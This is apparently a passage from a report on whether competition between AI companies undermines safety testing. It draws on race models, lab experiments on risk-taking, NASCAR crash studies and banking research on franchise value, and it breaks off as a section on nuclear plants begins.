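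Suppose a safe system would earn $10 billion from the whole market in the first period, an unsafe one would cost $30 billion in liability, and the chance that a system is unsafe is 30 percent. Releasing now would lose $2 billion on average. A test would reveal any danger, so companies that maximised their combined profit would wait for the result.

Competition can change this. If the second period matters twice as much as the first and the companies' systems have moderately similar risks (a correlation of 0.5), the outcome depends on how much of the market an early company can keep:

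| Market share kept by the early company | Expected gain from getting ahead | What the companies do |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | $0.6 billion | Both wait |
| 60% | $1.2 billion | Both wait or both release early |
| 70% | $2.4 billion | Both release early |

With a 60 percent share, each company releases early only if it expects the other to. If both did, they would split the market and the expected loss, so an early release would cost each of them $1 billion instead of $2 billion. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out. A company can therefore skip testing just because it expects its rival to, even if both would prefer to wait.

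When tests are accurate, companies with similar systems are more likely to race early. If one company's system is safe, the other's probably is too, so each expects stronger competition later and gains more from getting ahead. But if tests are poor, similarity also lets a company learn from its rival by waiting for it to release first and seeing whether anything goes wrong. If both wait, they may release later than would maximise their combined profit.

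In the model, the main effect of competition therefore depends on how likely a system is to be unsafe. As that chance rises, companies go from racing to release early to waiting for each other. At still higher levels, neither releases early whether they compete or cooperate, so competition does not distort their decisions.

This reassuring result for very dangerous systems depends on the company having enough to lose from an accident and being able to withdraw a bad product before it does further damage. A company can withdraw a faulty chatbot, but perhaps not a system that has escaped its control or an open-weight model that thousands of people have copied.

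### What the models assume

| Model | Companies | Prize | Who loses in a disaster | What "safety" is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and co-authors | Two or more | Goes to the best performer, though losers may benefit too | Every team | A precaution that slows the team |
| Emery and colleagues | Two | A lead improves the chance of winning | Both teams | The same, but the loser's precautions also matter |
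| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Any number | Goes to the first to reach AGI | Every firm, whether it races or not | Resources not used for speed |
| Polborn | Two or more | Depends on relative power | Every developer | Restrictions that cost nothing but reduce power |
| Gan | Three in the main case | Early arrival improves the chance of winning | Every company loses its future value | Slower research, with a fixed safety share |
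| Fudenberg and Koh | Two | Profits depend on both companies' technology | Both lose all later profits | Stopping for good |
| Choi and colleagues | Two | Larger market share for an early release | The company pays part and society bears the rest | Testing before release |

All of these models treat safety as something that makes a company slower or weaker, so they probably overestimate the conflict between safety and competitiveness when customers also value the safety research. They are more reliable for long tests, restrictions on powerful features and decisions to stop development.

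### Whether fewer companies would be safer

According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, mergers would make the race for AGI safer, as they do in the versions of the Armstrong and Gan models described above. A merger leaves fewer competitors. It also gives the merged company more resources, which further reduces the danger if the number of companies is below the critical size. But the gain may be limited if more than one company remains. In Gan's calculation, two racing companies still face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe.

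Polborn's model gives the strongest argument against partial consolidation. In this model, mergers that reduced ten developers to two would make each remaining developer more reckless if they valued winning less than they feared catastrophe. Only a merger into a single company would remove the contest. According to Choi and colleagues, putting two companies under joint control would prevent a race to release early, but it could also lead to earlier releases if each company had been waiting to learn from the other.

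Even a monopolist considers only its own losses. The floor in Fudenberg and Koh's model is the point where further progress stops being worth the risk to the company's profits, and people outside the company might want progress to stop much earlier. Gan's common rule maximises the companies' combined value, so it also leaves out everyone else's losses and customers' benefits from faster progress.

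Choi and colleagues show how far a monopolist's choice can be from the best one for society. Suppose a safe AI system brings the company $10 billion in profit and its customers another $20 billion in benefits, while an unsafe one does $180 billion of damage, of which the company pays $30 billion. If the company waits, it can test the system perfectly. It will release without waiting whenever it thinks the chance that the system is unsafe is below 25 percent, but society as a whole would be better off if it waited at any risk above 14 percent.

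The company would make the right choice if it had to pay $60 billion, a third of the damage, because it receives a third of the benefit. If it had to pay the full $180 billion, it would wait at any risk above 5 percent, which is too cautious by the model's standard. A company with less than $60 billion in assets would still release too early, no matter how few rivals it had.

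## Experiments in which people race for a prize

Researchers can test parts of the race models by paying people to compete for a prize. Most such experiments concern contests in general, but in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) designed a game in which each participant played a company developing a new technology.

### A race between two pretend companies

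Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants online and paired them at random. In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2 points. If the choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. When it ended, the player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

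The winner of a race could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in it. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round faced the maximum chance of a setback, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. A winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced half that chance, and the loser faced none. The table shows what players could expect to earn if they never changed their choice, and what the 338 participants in the main analysis did.

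| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Actual share of Unsafe choices after round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 points each | 61 points each | 109 against 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 points each | 27 points each | 49 against 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 points each | 7 points each | 12 against 5 | 56% |

Even at the highest risk, participants chose Unsafe more than half the time, although two players who always did so could expect only 7 points each instead of 59. One reason may be that a single Unsafe choice can win an otherwise even race. In a nine-round race against a player who always chose Safe, someone who chose Unsafe once would win by half a step with only a 10 percent chance of a setback, and could expect about 99 points. Nearly level teams face the same temptation in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

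Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent. They also predicted that people who accepted more risk in a separate gambling task would differ from others in how often they chose Unsafe. The results supported neither prediction.

The 10 percent group did choose Unsafe more often than the other two, but this comparison is weaker. Fernández Domingos and Han added the group after seeing the first results, and South Africans made up 69 percent of it, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk. The result gives little support to the idea that competitors become more careful when they have more to lose, though the study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

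### Responding to a rival and falling behind

The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous choice. A participant otherwise equally likely to choose either option had about a 70 percent chance of choosing Unsafe after the rival had chosen it. Some of this link may reflect lasting differences between pairs instead of retaliation from one round to the next. In a second analysis that allowed each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, the link was much weaker and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

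The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker still. The effect of being ahead depended on what the two players had chosen in the previous round. The next table uses the paper's estimates to show how a lead of one full step would change the behaviour of someone who would choose Unsafe half the time in a level race.

| Choices in the previous round | Chance of choosing Unsafe when one step ahead |
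|---|---|
| Both Safe | 43% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | 48% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | 54% |
| Both Unsafe | 55% |

Leaders were significantly more careful than followers only after both players had chosen Safe, which happened in a minority of rounds. That difference was barely significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out participants' first choices. In a simpler analysis that combined all four situations, leaders chose Unsafe slightly more often than followers, but the difference was not significant.

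A player can get ahead in this game only by choosing Unsafe more often than the rival. The leaders therefore include many people who were inclined to choose Unsafe from the start, which could hide a tendency to choose it less often once ahead. Giving randomly chosen participants a head start would separate the two effects.

The experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so it cannot show how much of the Unsafe play came from competition. Unsafe choices earned more in every round, whatever the other player did, and some participants may have chosen them for that reason alone.

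### More rivals and pointless risks

People in a contest may also take risks that do not help them win. *No guts, no glory* (Eriksen and Kvaløy 2015) tested this with 192 Norwegian students, who competed in groups of two or four for 15 rounds. Each student started every round with 100 tokens and could bet any number of them in a lottery. The lottery had a 20 percent chance of paying four times the bet and otherwise paid nothing. The student with the most tokens at the end of the round won a cash prize, and the others got nothing.

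The best bet is always zero. A student who bets less than all three rivals wins whenever the rivals all lose their bets, which happens 51 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A student who bets more than the others has to win their own bet, which happens only 20 percent of the time.

| Group | Average bet | Share of students' bets that were zero |
|---|---|---|
| Two students | 17.8 | 63% |
| Four students | 36.7 | 28% |
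| Four students, told the winner's total | 50.5 | 20% |
| The same, with a lottery that paid ten times the bet | 52.1 | 18% |

The larger lottery payout hardly changed the bets, which suggests that the students were trying to win the prize, not just collect tokens.

Students in groups of four bet about twice as much as students in pairs. The gap was small and statistically uncertain in the first round, but it grew because students in pairs learned faster. By the last round, 75 percent of them bet nothing, compared with 28 percent of those in groups of four.

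Students may have bet more in groups of four partly because the mistake cost them less than in pairs. If the rivals bet nothing, a student in a pair who bets lowers the chance of winning from 50 to 20 percent. With a prize of 50 Norwegian kroner, this costs 15 kroner on average. In a group of four, the chance falls only from 25 to 20 percent, which costs 5 kroner on average with a prize of 100. Eriksen and Kvaløy kept the best strategy the same, but the penalty for ignoring it was smaller in the larger group. The experiment is therefore only moderate evidence that extra rivals make people reckless. It also doesn't contradict Polborn's model, in which two rivals can be more reckless than ten, because Polborn's result depends on a catastrophe that destroys everyone.

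The effect of information about the winner is more convincing, since the size of the group and the prize stayed the same. On average, students bet about 14 tokens more if they learned the winner's total, and they bet more after rounds with a high winning total. Winners with very high totals had gambled and been lucky, but the students didn't see the many gambles that had failed. AI companies may get a similarly misleading picture if they see a rival's successful release but not the shortcuts that went wrong inside other companies.

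Students who had just won a round bet less in the next one. But everyone started each round with 100 tokens, so this is not evidence about how people behave when they have a lead to protect.

### When a leader should copy a gamble

In many contests, a contestant who is behind has good reason to gamble because playing safe means certain defeat. The leader's best choice is less obvious. Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, studied this problem in theory and in the laboratory. Two contestants chose between a safe and a risky strategy at the same time, and one of them could start with a lead. The best choices depended on the size of the lead and on how far the two gambles tended to succeed or fail together (their correlation). Participants mostly behaved as the theory predicted.

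A simple example shows why the correlation matters. One contestant is 10 points ahead. The safe strategy leaves a contestant's score unchanged, while the risky one moves it up or down by a random amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 10 points. If both play safe, the leader is certain to win. If the follower gambles, the leader's chance of winning depends on the leader's own choice:

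| Leader's choice when the follower gambles | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Play safe | 84% |
| Gamble, with unrelated outcomes | 76% |
| Gamble, with a correlation of 0.9 | 99% |

With normally distributed outcomes, the leader does better to copy the follower's gamble whenever the correlation between their outcomes is above 0.5. Two AI companies could be in this position if the follower adopts a risky training method that will probably work for both or for neither. A leader that copies the method keeps its lead in either case. A company that is ahead may therefore take a risk only because a rival has taken it.

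*Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* (Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach, 2017) used a natural experiment with professional teams and found no support for the prediction that those who are behind take more risk.

### Prizes, crowding and accidents in motor racing

Racing drivers compete for far more money than students do, and they risk injury. But the studies of drivers are observational. Researchers did not set the prizes or ranks, so other differences between the races could explain the results.

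In *The Incentive Effects of Tournament Compensation Systems*, Becker and Huselid (1992) examined 28 races from the 1990 season of NASCAR, the main American stock car series. They measured the prize spread, the gap between the average prize for the top 20 places and the average for the places below. They also counted caution laps as a sign of dangerous driving. Drivers must complete these laps slowly and without overtaking while crews clear the track, and the average race had 38 of them.

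Across all 28 races, Becker and Huselid found no relationship between the spread and the number of caution laps. When they let the relationship change at a spread of about $14,200, each extra $1,000 was associated with 5.5 fewer caution laps below that point and 4.5 more above it. Drivers' measured performance stopped improving once the spread passed its average of $11,400, so in these figures the largest spreads came with more accidents but no better driving.

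The evidence for the increase in accidents is thin. The upward part of the pattern depends on at most three races, the only ones with spreads above about $13,000, and each may have been unusual in other ways. Becker and Huselid also left out the Daytona race because its purse was so much larger than the rest. When they included it, the effect became considerably weaker, although the effect should have been easiest to see in a race with an exceptionally large prize.

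Bothner, Kang and Stuart (2007), in *Competitive crowding and risk taking in a tournament*, studied NASCAR's top series from 1990 to 2003. They estimated each driver's chance of crashing in a race from the number of competitors close behind and close ahead in the rankings. Drivers crashed more often when many lower-ranked rivals were close enough to overtake them. The threat of being overtaken had a stronger effect than the opportunity to overtake others, and its effect was strongest when the rankings had become fairly stable.

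These drivers seem to have taken risks more to avoid losing a place than to gain one. This danger differs from the one in the title of Fernández Domingos and Han's paper, because a driver threatened from behind may still be near the front. But closely ranked drivers probably also have similar speeds, so they may spend more of the race near one another on the track and collide more often even if they drive just as carefully.

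NASCAR introduced a late-season play-off called the Chase for the Cup, in which the leading drivers compete for the title while the others race alongside them. *Tournament Chasing NASCAR Style* (O'Roark, Wood and Demblowski, 2012) found more accidents in these races. The higher stakes could explain this, but so could the mix of title contenders and drivers with little left to lose.

### From players to companies

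These studies are better evidence of which way people respond than of how strongly they respond. Researchers can't use the fact that a student bets 20 more tokens against extra rivals to estimate how many weeks of testing an AI company would give up.

In the game about AI, only winners could suffer a setback, and it harmed neither outsiders nor the rival. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player could therefore do well by deliberately staying half a step behind. Staying behind would not protect a company from a disaster caused by the leader's system. Participants might have been more careful if their choices could have hurt other people, or they might have counted on their rivals to be careful for them.

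Players also decided alone, and in the AI game they had at most two minutes. A company's decision passes through managers, lawyers and a board, any of whom could stop a gamble, and courts may later make the company pay for the damage. But the managers, lawyers and board may also push for speed if investors expect the company to lead.

Time could make companies either more or less careful than the players. Students in Eriksen and Kvaløy's pairs cut their average bet from 31 tokens in the first round to 15 in the last, so practice helped them. Companies have years to learn from small failures, but they cannot learn in the same way from a catastrophe that happens once. A delay of several months also hurts a company far more than losing half a step hurts a player in a game that takes a few minutes.

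### Whether a secure leader is safer

The race models predict that a competitor with a large lead can take more safety precautions than a leader in a close race. Dafoe, a researcher in AI governance, attributes this to competitive pressure, which he describes as how much a little more investment improves the chance of winning. The pressure is high when competitors are nearly level and low when one is so far ahead or behind that extra effort makes no difference.

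If luck changes the final gap between two competitors by an amount with a standard deviation of 10 points, one more point of speed raises either competitor's chance of winning by about 4 percentage points when they are level. It adds 2.4 percentage points when the gap is 10 points, and only 0.5 when the gap is 20 points.

The motor racing results fit this prediction, because drivers crashed more when rivals were close enough to take their place. The AI game supports it only weakly, since leaders were clearly more careful in just one of the four situations.

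The same calculation shows why a large lead may not make the follower more careful. A follower who is 20 points behind has a 2 percent chance of winning and gains almost nothing from a little more speed. But if a reckless strategy doubles the standard deviation to 20 points, the follower's chance rises to 16 percent. If a losing company's system can also cause a disaster, as Emery and colleagues assume, a wider gap could put the public in greater danger even if it makes the leader more careful.

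## Evidence from banks

Economists have studied the link between market power and risk-taking more closely in banking than in any other industry. A bank's accounts show its capital, which is the owners' money that would absorb losses before anyone else had to. Enough banks fail for researchers to compare failure rates. Governments have also opened banking to new competitors at different times in different places, so researchers can compare banks that faced new rivals with similar banks that did not.

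Bank failures cause a lot of external harm too. Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000), in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, cite an estimate that the US savings and loan crisis, a wave of failures among mortgage lenders, cost $180 billion, or 3.2 percent of GDP. They also cite World Bank figures that put the cost of crises in other countries at up to 40 percent of GDP.

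### Why American banks became riskier in the 1980s

The US government began insuring bank deposits in the 1930s. For decades it charged every bank the same rate, however risky its loans were, so a bank that gambled could keep the gains and leave the insurer with much of the losses. Yet major problems appeared only in the early 1980s. *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) proposed an explanation. Limits on competition had made a bank's charter (its licence to operate) valuable, and a bank that failed would lose it. As competition grew, charters lost value and banks had less reason to be careful. Banking economists often call franchise value "charter value".

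Keeley tested this idea on 85 large US bank holding companies, using data from 1970 to 1986. He measured charter value as the market value of a bank's assets divided by their value in its accounts. Suppose the accounts list assets of $100 billion and debts of $94 billion, and the bank's shares are worth $9 billion. The market value of its assets is then $103 billion, the sum of its debts and shares, and the ratio is 1.03. The extra 3 percent is a rough estimate of what the charter is worth.

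Banks with higher ratios had more capital, measured at market prices, and paid less interest on deposits above the insurance limit. A higher share price raises both the ratio and the market value of capital, so the result for capital is partly built into the measures. The result for interest is more convincing, because these depositors could lose money if the bank failed and so demanded a rate that reflected how risky they thought it was. However, good management might produce both a high share price and low risk, without the first causing the second.

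Furlong and Kwan (2005), in *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*, studied US banks from 1986 to 2003 and found that charter value clearly restrained risk-taking in the earlier years, when charter values were low on average. The effect later faded even though charter values rose substantially. Furlong and Kwan think this happened because banks held more capital by then, and because regulators and investors had become better at making risky banks pay for their risks. Charter value may therefore matter most where other restraints are weak.

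### How competition can make gambling pay

The model by Hellmann and colleagues shows how competition could have this effect. Banks compete for deposits by offering interest, then choose between prudent loans and a gamble. The gamble has a lower expected return but pays the bank more if it succeeds. If it fails, the regulator closes the bank and the deposit insurer covers the shortfall.

Suppose a bank has $100 billion in deposits and no capital. It can make prudent loans that earn 6 percent, or it can take a gamble with a 90 percent chance of earning 10 percent and a 10 percent chance of losing half the money. The gamble's expected return is only 4 percent. The bank values each year's profit 10 percent less for every year it has to wait.

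| | Depositors get 2 percent | Depositors get 3 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit from prudent loans | $4 billion | $3 billion |
| Extra profit expected this year from gambling | $3.2 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Value of future profits if the bank stays prudent | $36 billion | $27 billion |
| Expected loss of those profits from gambling | $3.6 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Better choice for the bank | Prudent loans | Gamble |

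When competition raises the deposit rate by one percentage point, the bank gambles because it has less future profit to lose. The gain from gambling hardly changes.

Competition for customers adds a second danger. At a deposit rate of 2.4 percent, this bank would be indifferent between gambling and prudence. But gambling would bring in an expected $6.8 billion this year and prudence only $3.6 billion, so an extra dollar of deposits is worth almost twice as much to a bank that intends to gamble. That bank can gain by offering slightly more interest than its rivals, taking some of their depositors and gambling with the money. Hellmann and colleagues call this the market-stealing effect.

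Regulators usually respond by requiring more capital, which has two opposing effects in the model. Suppose the bank that pays 2 percent must add $10 billion of its owners' money. The owners would lose that money if a gamble failed, so the expected gain from gambling falls from $3.2 billion to $2.5 billion. But if investors require a return of 15 percent on the new capital and prudent loans earn only 6 percent, the requirement costs the bank $0.9 billion a year. The future profits it would expect to lose by gambling then fall from $3.6 billion to $2.8 billion. The bank's net incentive to be prudent shrinks slightly, from $0.4 billion to $0.3 billion. If investors required only 10 percent, the incentive would grow to $0.7 billion.

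Hellmann and colleagues therefore favour combining capital rules with a ceiling on deposit rates, which protects franchise value directly. The United States had such a ceiling and abolished it before the savings and loan crisis. But while it was in force in the 1960s and 1970s, banks that could not compete on interest gave away toasters and opened extra branches, which used up part of the profit that was supposed to keep them careful.

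### Borrowers take risks too

A bank with market power can also charge its borrowers more, which may lead the borrowers to take more risks. Boyd and de Nicoló (2005) used this argument in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* to challenge the view that competition makes banks reckless. They described the existing evidence as "mixed" and showed that banks could become riskier as their markets became more concentrated.

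A small business that borrows $100,000 and has no other assets might choose between a safe project that returns $120,000 for certain and a risky one that returns $132,000 half the time and nothing otherwise. At 5 percent interest, the safe project leaves the owner with $15,000 and the risky one with $13,500 on average, so the owner chooses the safe project. At 10 percent, the figures are $10,000 and $11,000, so the owner chooses the risky one. A bank that raises its rate only to earn more from a safe loan can therefore end up with a risky loan.

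Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal (2007), in *Bank Competition, Risk, and Asset Allocations*, developed a model in which more competition lowers a bank's risk of failure. They found support for it in data on about 2,500 US banks in 2003 and about 2,600 banks in 134 non-industrialised countries. But comparisons across markets cannot easily separate the effect of competition from the effects of other differences between the markets. A poor region, for example, may have both few banks and many failing businesses.

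Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010) combined the two arguments in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* Lower loan rates make borrowers safer, but they also leave the bank with less interest from good loans to cover losses on bad ones. As competition increases from a low level, the first effect can dominate and make failures less likely. Once competition is strong, the second effect dominates and further competition makes failures more likely. The relationship between competition and failure risk can therefore be U-shaped.

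In the following example of this pattern, a bank without capital pays depositors 2 percent and recovers half of each loan that goes bad. The usual default rates are invented, but they fall as the interest rate on loans falls, as Boyd and de Nicoló's argument implies.

| Interest on loans | Usual default rate | Default rate at which the bank fails | Rise in defaults that the bank can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
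| 10 percent (little competition) | 5 percent | 13.3 percent | 2.7 times the usual rate |
| 7 percent | 2.5 percent | 8.8 percent | 3.5 times |
| 4 percent (strong competition) | 2 percent | 3.7 percent | 1.9 times |

*Competition and Risk Taking in Banking*, a theoretical paper that revisits the charter value argument, finds that a bank facing more competition may respond by choosing safer borrowers, but that its thinner margins still make it more likely overall to fail in a bad year.

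A bank's failure is itself the harm that regulators want to prevent, so they worry about thin margins as well as careless lending. But an AI company can go bankrupt without hurting the public, and a profitable one can still cause a serious accident. Banking studies that measure how much risk banks choose to take are therefore more useful for AI.

### Towns with 6,000 people

The clearest evidence that competition increases risk comes from the nineteenth century, when the United States had no central bank and no federal deposit insurance. *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (Carlson, Correia and Luck, 2022) uses a rule that founding a national bank in a town of more than 6,000 people required twice as much capital as in a smaller town. The higher requirement applied only to new banks, so when the ten-yearly census showed that a town had passed 6,000 people,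 its existing banks gained protection from new competitors.

Apart from this rule, a town of 6,100 people probably differs little from one of 5,900. Carlson and colleagues compared towns just above and just below the line after the censuses of 1870, 1880 and 1890, using the balance sheets of all national banks from 1867 to 1904. A replication by Calef, Chzhen and colleagues (2023), *A Comment on "The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability"*, gives the main published results. Over the next decade, an average of 0.21 to 0.27 fewer national banks entered each town above the line. This is a large difference, because most of the towns had only one or two banks. Existing banks in the towns above the line increased their lending by 12 to 15 percentage points less, and their failure rate was about 8 percentage points lower.

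Protected banks also had more capital relative to their loans, according to an earlier draft by Carlson and colleagues. Banks in the more open towns held more property seized from borrowers, which suggests that they had lent less cautiously.

The threat of competition alone seems to have changed how banks behaved. Lending by protected banks slowed as soon as officials published the census, before a difference in the number of new banks could build up. Carlson and colleagues found a similar pattern in towns where the number of banks did not change during the decade. They think banks in the more open towns lent more partly to discourage newcomers. Counting competitors would not have shown this pressure, just as a concentration index can fail to show fierce rivalry between a few companies.

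The size of the effect on failures is uncertain. The draft put the difference at 5 percentage points instead of 8, and the average failure rate over a decade was only about 4 percent. Calef and colleagues reproduced almost all of the published figures and found the results mostly robust, but several lost statistical significance when they removed the most extreme 1 percent of values at each end of the data. Some results also changed with different towns or added control variables.

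Caution also had a drawback, as counties where banks faced less competition had lower farm output per person ten years later. Protecting an AI company from competition could have a similar drawback if the company were slower to release useful products as well as dangerous ones.

### When American states let in outside banks

Most modern evidence comes from the removal of US restrictions on where banks could operate. States opened their markets to banks from other states at different times, mainly in the 1980s and 1990s. *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* (Jiang, Levine and Lin, 2023) combines these dates with each bank's distance from other states. When two neighbouring states opened their markets to each other, a bank near the border probably faced more new competition than one several hundred miles away. Jiang and colleagues could therefore compare banks within the same state, which were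 all subject to the same changes in state law.

They found that stronger competition substantially increased banks' risk. It also reduced profits, pricing power and charter values, and pushed banks into riskier services outside traditional lending. These effects match the steps in the franchise value argument, and the study's design is much stronger than a simple comparison of concentrated and unconcentrated markets.

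Other work on deregulation is more favourable to competition. As Furlong and Kwan report, Jayaratne and Strahan found in 1998 that loan losses and operating costs fell after states allowed banks to open branches more freely, apparently because efficient banks took business from inefficient ones. Berger, Öztekin and Roman (2017) suggest several reasons why competition after deregulation might lead banks to aim for higher capital ratios, such as cheaper capital and better opportunities to grow, which would contradict part of Keeley's account.

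Part of the disagreement may arise because the reforms changed more than competition. A bank that can open branches in several states faces more competitors, but it also gains borrowers who do not all depend on one local economy, which can make it safer for reasons unrelated to competition. The nineteenth-century study largely avoids this problem because the population rule did not change where a bank could lend.

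Competition also seems to have made banks more honest about their losses. Jiang, Levine and Lin (2016), in *Competition and Bank Opacity*, found that banks facing more competition made fewer unusual adjustments to the sums they set aside for bad loans and had to correct their published accounts less often. A similar effect among AI companies would be valuable, since outsiders depend heavily on what they disclose. But AI companies have no standard for reporting safety tests that is as settled as the common standard banks must follow when they publish accounts.

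A bank's position in its market may affect its risk-taking more than the number of rivals does. Dursun-de Neef and Gehrig, in *Credit Market Competition and Bank Capitalization*, studied regional US mortgage markets. When competition increased, banks with large market shares reduced their capital and took more risk, while banks with small shares did the opposite. The difference depended on market share, not the bank's overall size. A market leader whose position is threatened may therefore become less careful, even if its smaller rivals do not. This is consistent with the finding that racing drivers crashed more often when lower-ranked rivals were close behind them.

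Zigraiova and Havranek (2016), in *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, pooled the published estimates and found that, on average, competition had almost no practical effect on stability. A separate set of 35 studies gave the same result. But an average near zero could hide large effects in opposite directions. Beck, De Jonghe and Schepens (2013), in *Bank Competition and Stability*, found that the relationship varied greatly between countries. For example, competition made banks more fragile where deposit insurance was more generous and where the law put tighter limits on what banks could do.

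The average also combines weak studies with strong ones. The two studies that best isolate the effect of competition, one using the census rule and the other using distance from newly opened states, both found that competition increased risk-taking. That makes the franchise value argument more credible for banks than the pooled average suggests, though both studies come from one country.

### Banks that expect a rescue

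Governments sometimes rescue a large bank because its collapse would damage the whole economy. If the owners expect a rescue, the threat of losing their future profits restrains them less. In the earlier example, the bank that paid 2 percent stayed prudent because gambling put $3.6 billion of future profits at risk for a gain of $3.2 billion. With a one-in-four chance that a rescue would preserve the owners' stake, their expected loss would fall to $2.7 billion and they would gamble.

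A rescue may instead wipe out the owners and protect only those who lent the bank money. The owners then still have a great deal to lose, but lenders have little reason to charge a risky bank more interest, so taking risks costs the bank less. Cheaper borrowing also makes the bank more profitable, which raises its franchise value and gives the owners some reason to protect that value. Size can therefore lead a bank to take more risk or less.

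Attempts to limit rescues can also backfire. A 1991 US law allowed the authorities to protect a failing bank's uninsured lenders only if its collapse would seriously harm the economy or the financial system. Two thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and two thirds of the deposit insurer's directors had to agree, and the Treasury secretary had to approve. Furlong and Kwan explain that the law may have made investors more confident that very large banks would be rescued, because it set out a procedure for doing so. The ten largest bank holding companies increased their share of the industry's assets from 35 percent in 1992 to 61 percent in 2004, so a larger part of the industry was in banks that might be rescued.

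German savings banks provide more direct evidence that guarantees encourage risk. *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2014) studied savings banks that lost their government guarantees after a decision in 2001. These banks then reduced their credit risk, partly by refusing loans to their riskiest borrowers. Many of the banks were small, which suggests that the guarantee itself mattered, not just the bank's size.

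No AI company has been publicly promised a rescue as those banks were. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the US government could help guarantee the financing of its chips, then withdrew the suggestion. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, responded that there would be no federal bailout and that other companies would replace one that failed. His view is plausible while several companies sell similar models, but would become less so if one of them pulled far ahead or if many suppliers depended on its payments. Anthropic's commitments of about $895 billion already make its survival important to the companies that build and run its data centres.

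The closer equivalent of a bank rescue would be a government letting an AI company keep operating after a serious accident because hospitals, businesses and the army relied on its models. This case matters more for safety than bankruptcy does. A company that expected this would have less to fear from cutting corners on safety. A 50-person firm that sells a coding assistant could hardly expect it, so the danger grows with how much others depend on a company, not just with its profits.

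### How far the comparison with AI companies holds

AI companies do not take insured deposits, so they cannot raise cheap money from savers who have no reason to care about risk. This difference weakens the comparison less than it seems to. Hellmann and colleagues obtained the same main results in a version of their model without deposit insurance, and the towns in the census study had no deposit insurance either. People outside an AI company whom an accident might harm also resemble a deposit insurer that charges every bank the same rate, because they bear part of the risk and the company pays them nothing extra when it takes more.

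The absence of a regulator like those in banking is a greater problem. In the model, an official inspects each bank's books at the end of every period and closes the bank if it cannot repay its depositors. Franchise value restrains the bank because a bank that fails reliably loses that value. An AI company that cuts its testing and has a near miss may lose nothing, since outsiders may never hear of it. The same franchise value would then restrain an AI company much less than a bank. However, Furlong and Kwan's results suggest that franchise value matters more when capital rules and investors do less to control risk. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

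Capital rules also have no exact counterpart in AI, but AI regulation could have the same two opposing effects. A rule that made every developer use 20 percent of its computing power for safety would directly increase safety work. It would also reduce future profits if developers could not raise their prices, leaving them with less to lose from risks the rule did not cover. In banking, the second effect outweighs the first only when capital is expensive and banks care a great deal about the future. Nobody has measured the equivalent conditions for AI.

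The argument about borrowers applies poorly to AI companies. In Boyd and de Nicoló's model, borrowers gamble because they owe a fixed sum and can walk away if the project fails. Most customers of AI companies pay for what they use and owe nothing afterwards. A small firm that pays most of its revenue to a model supplier might cut its own testing if the supplier raised its prices, but that link is weaker than the one between a lender and a debtor. The borrower argument is the main reason to expect concentration to make banks riskier, so the case that competition improves safety is weaker in AI than in banking, at least where it depends on the price customers pay.

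AI companies may be racing to hold most of a market for years, and banks have no prize quite like that. A bank that approves loans a month before its rivals gains only some customers. The closest parallels in banking are the market-stealing effect and the nineteenth-century banks that expanded their lending to keep newcomers out. Banking studies therefore mostly measure how competition reduces a company's existing profits. They leave out much of the extra gain from being first, so they could understate how strongly competition discourages caution in AI.

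Keeley's ratio of market value to book value also would not measure Anthropic's reasons for caution. For the banks, a ratio above one largely reflected protected profits that a failure would destroy. Anthropic's ratio would be very high, but much of its value depends on future growth.

Even profits from existing customers can disappear quickly. The San Francisco Fed (2024) explains that a bank's franchise value can protect it when interest rates change, but that this protection is limited if depositors run. Silicon Valley Bank, the sixteenth largest in the United States, failed in the spring of 2023, and the stress spread to other banks within days. AI companies can also lose their customers, though probably over months. A company losing them would have less and less profit to protect. It might then behave like the insolvent banks that Hellmann and colleagues describe as "gambling on their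 resurrection", which take large risks because only a lucky success can save them.

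## Evidence from nuclear plants, airlines, hospitals and vehicle inspection

Accidents at nuclear plants, airlines and hospitals can kill people, whereas a bank failure mostly costs other people money. Regulators have counted accidents and near misses in these three industries for decades, and researchers have used the counts to test whether profit and competition affect safety. Researchers studying banks had to measure financial risk instead.

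### Reactors that earn money only while they run

Until the late 1990s, utilities owned nearly all US nuclear reactors, and state regulators set the utilities' prices to cover their costs plus a return on investment. Many states then opened electricity generation to competition, and utilities sold about half of the reactors to independent companies that had to sell power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

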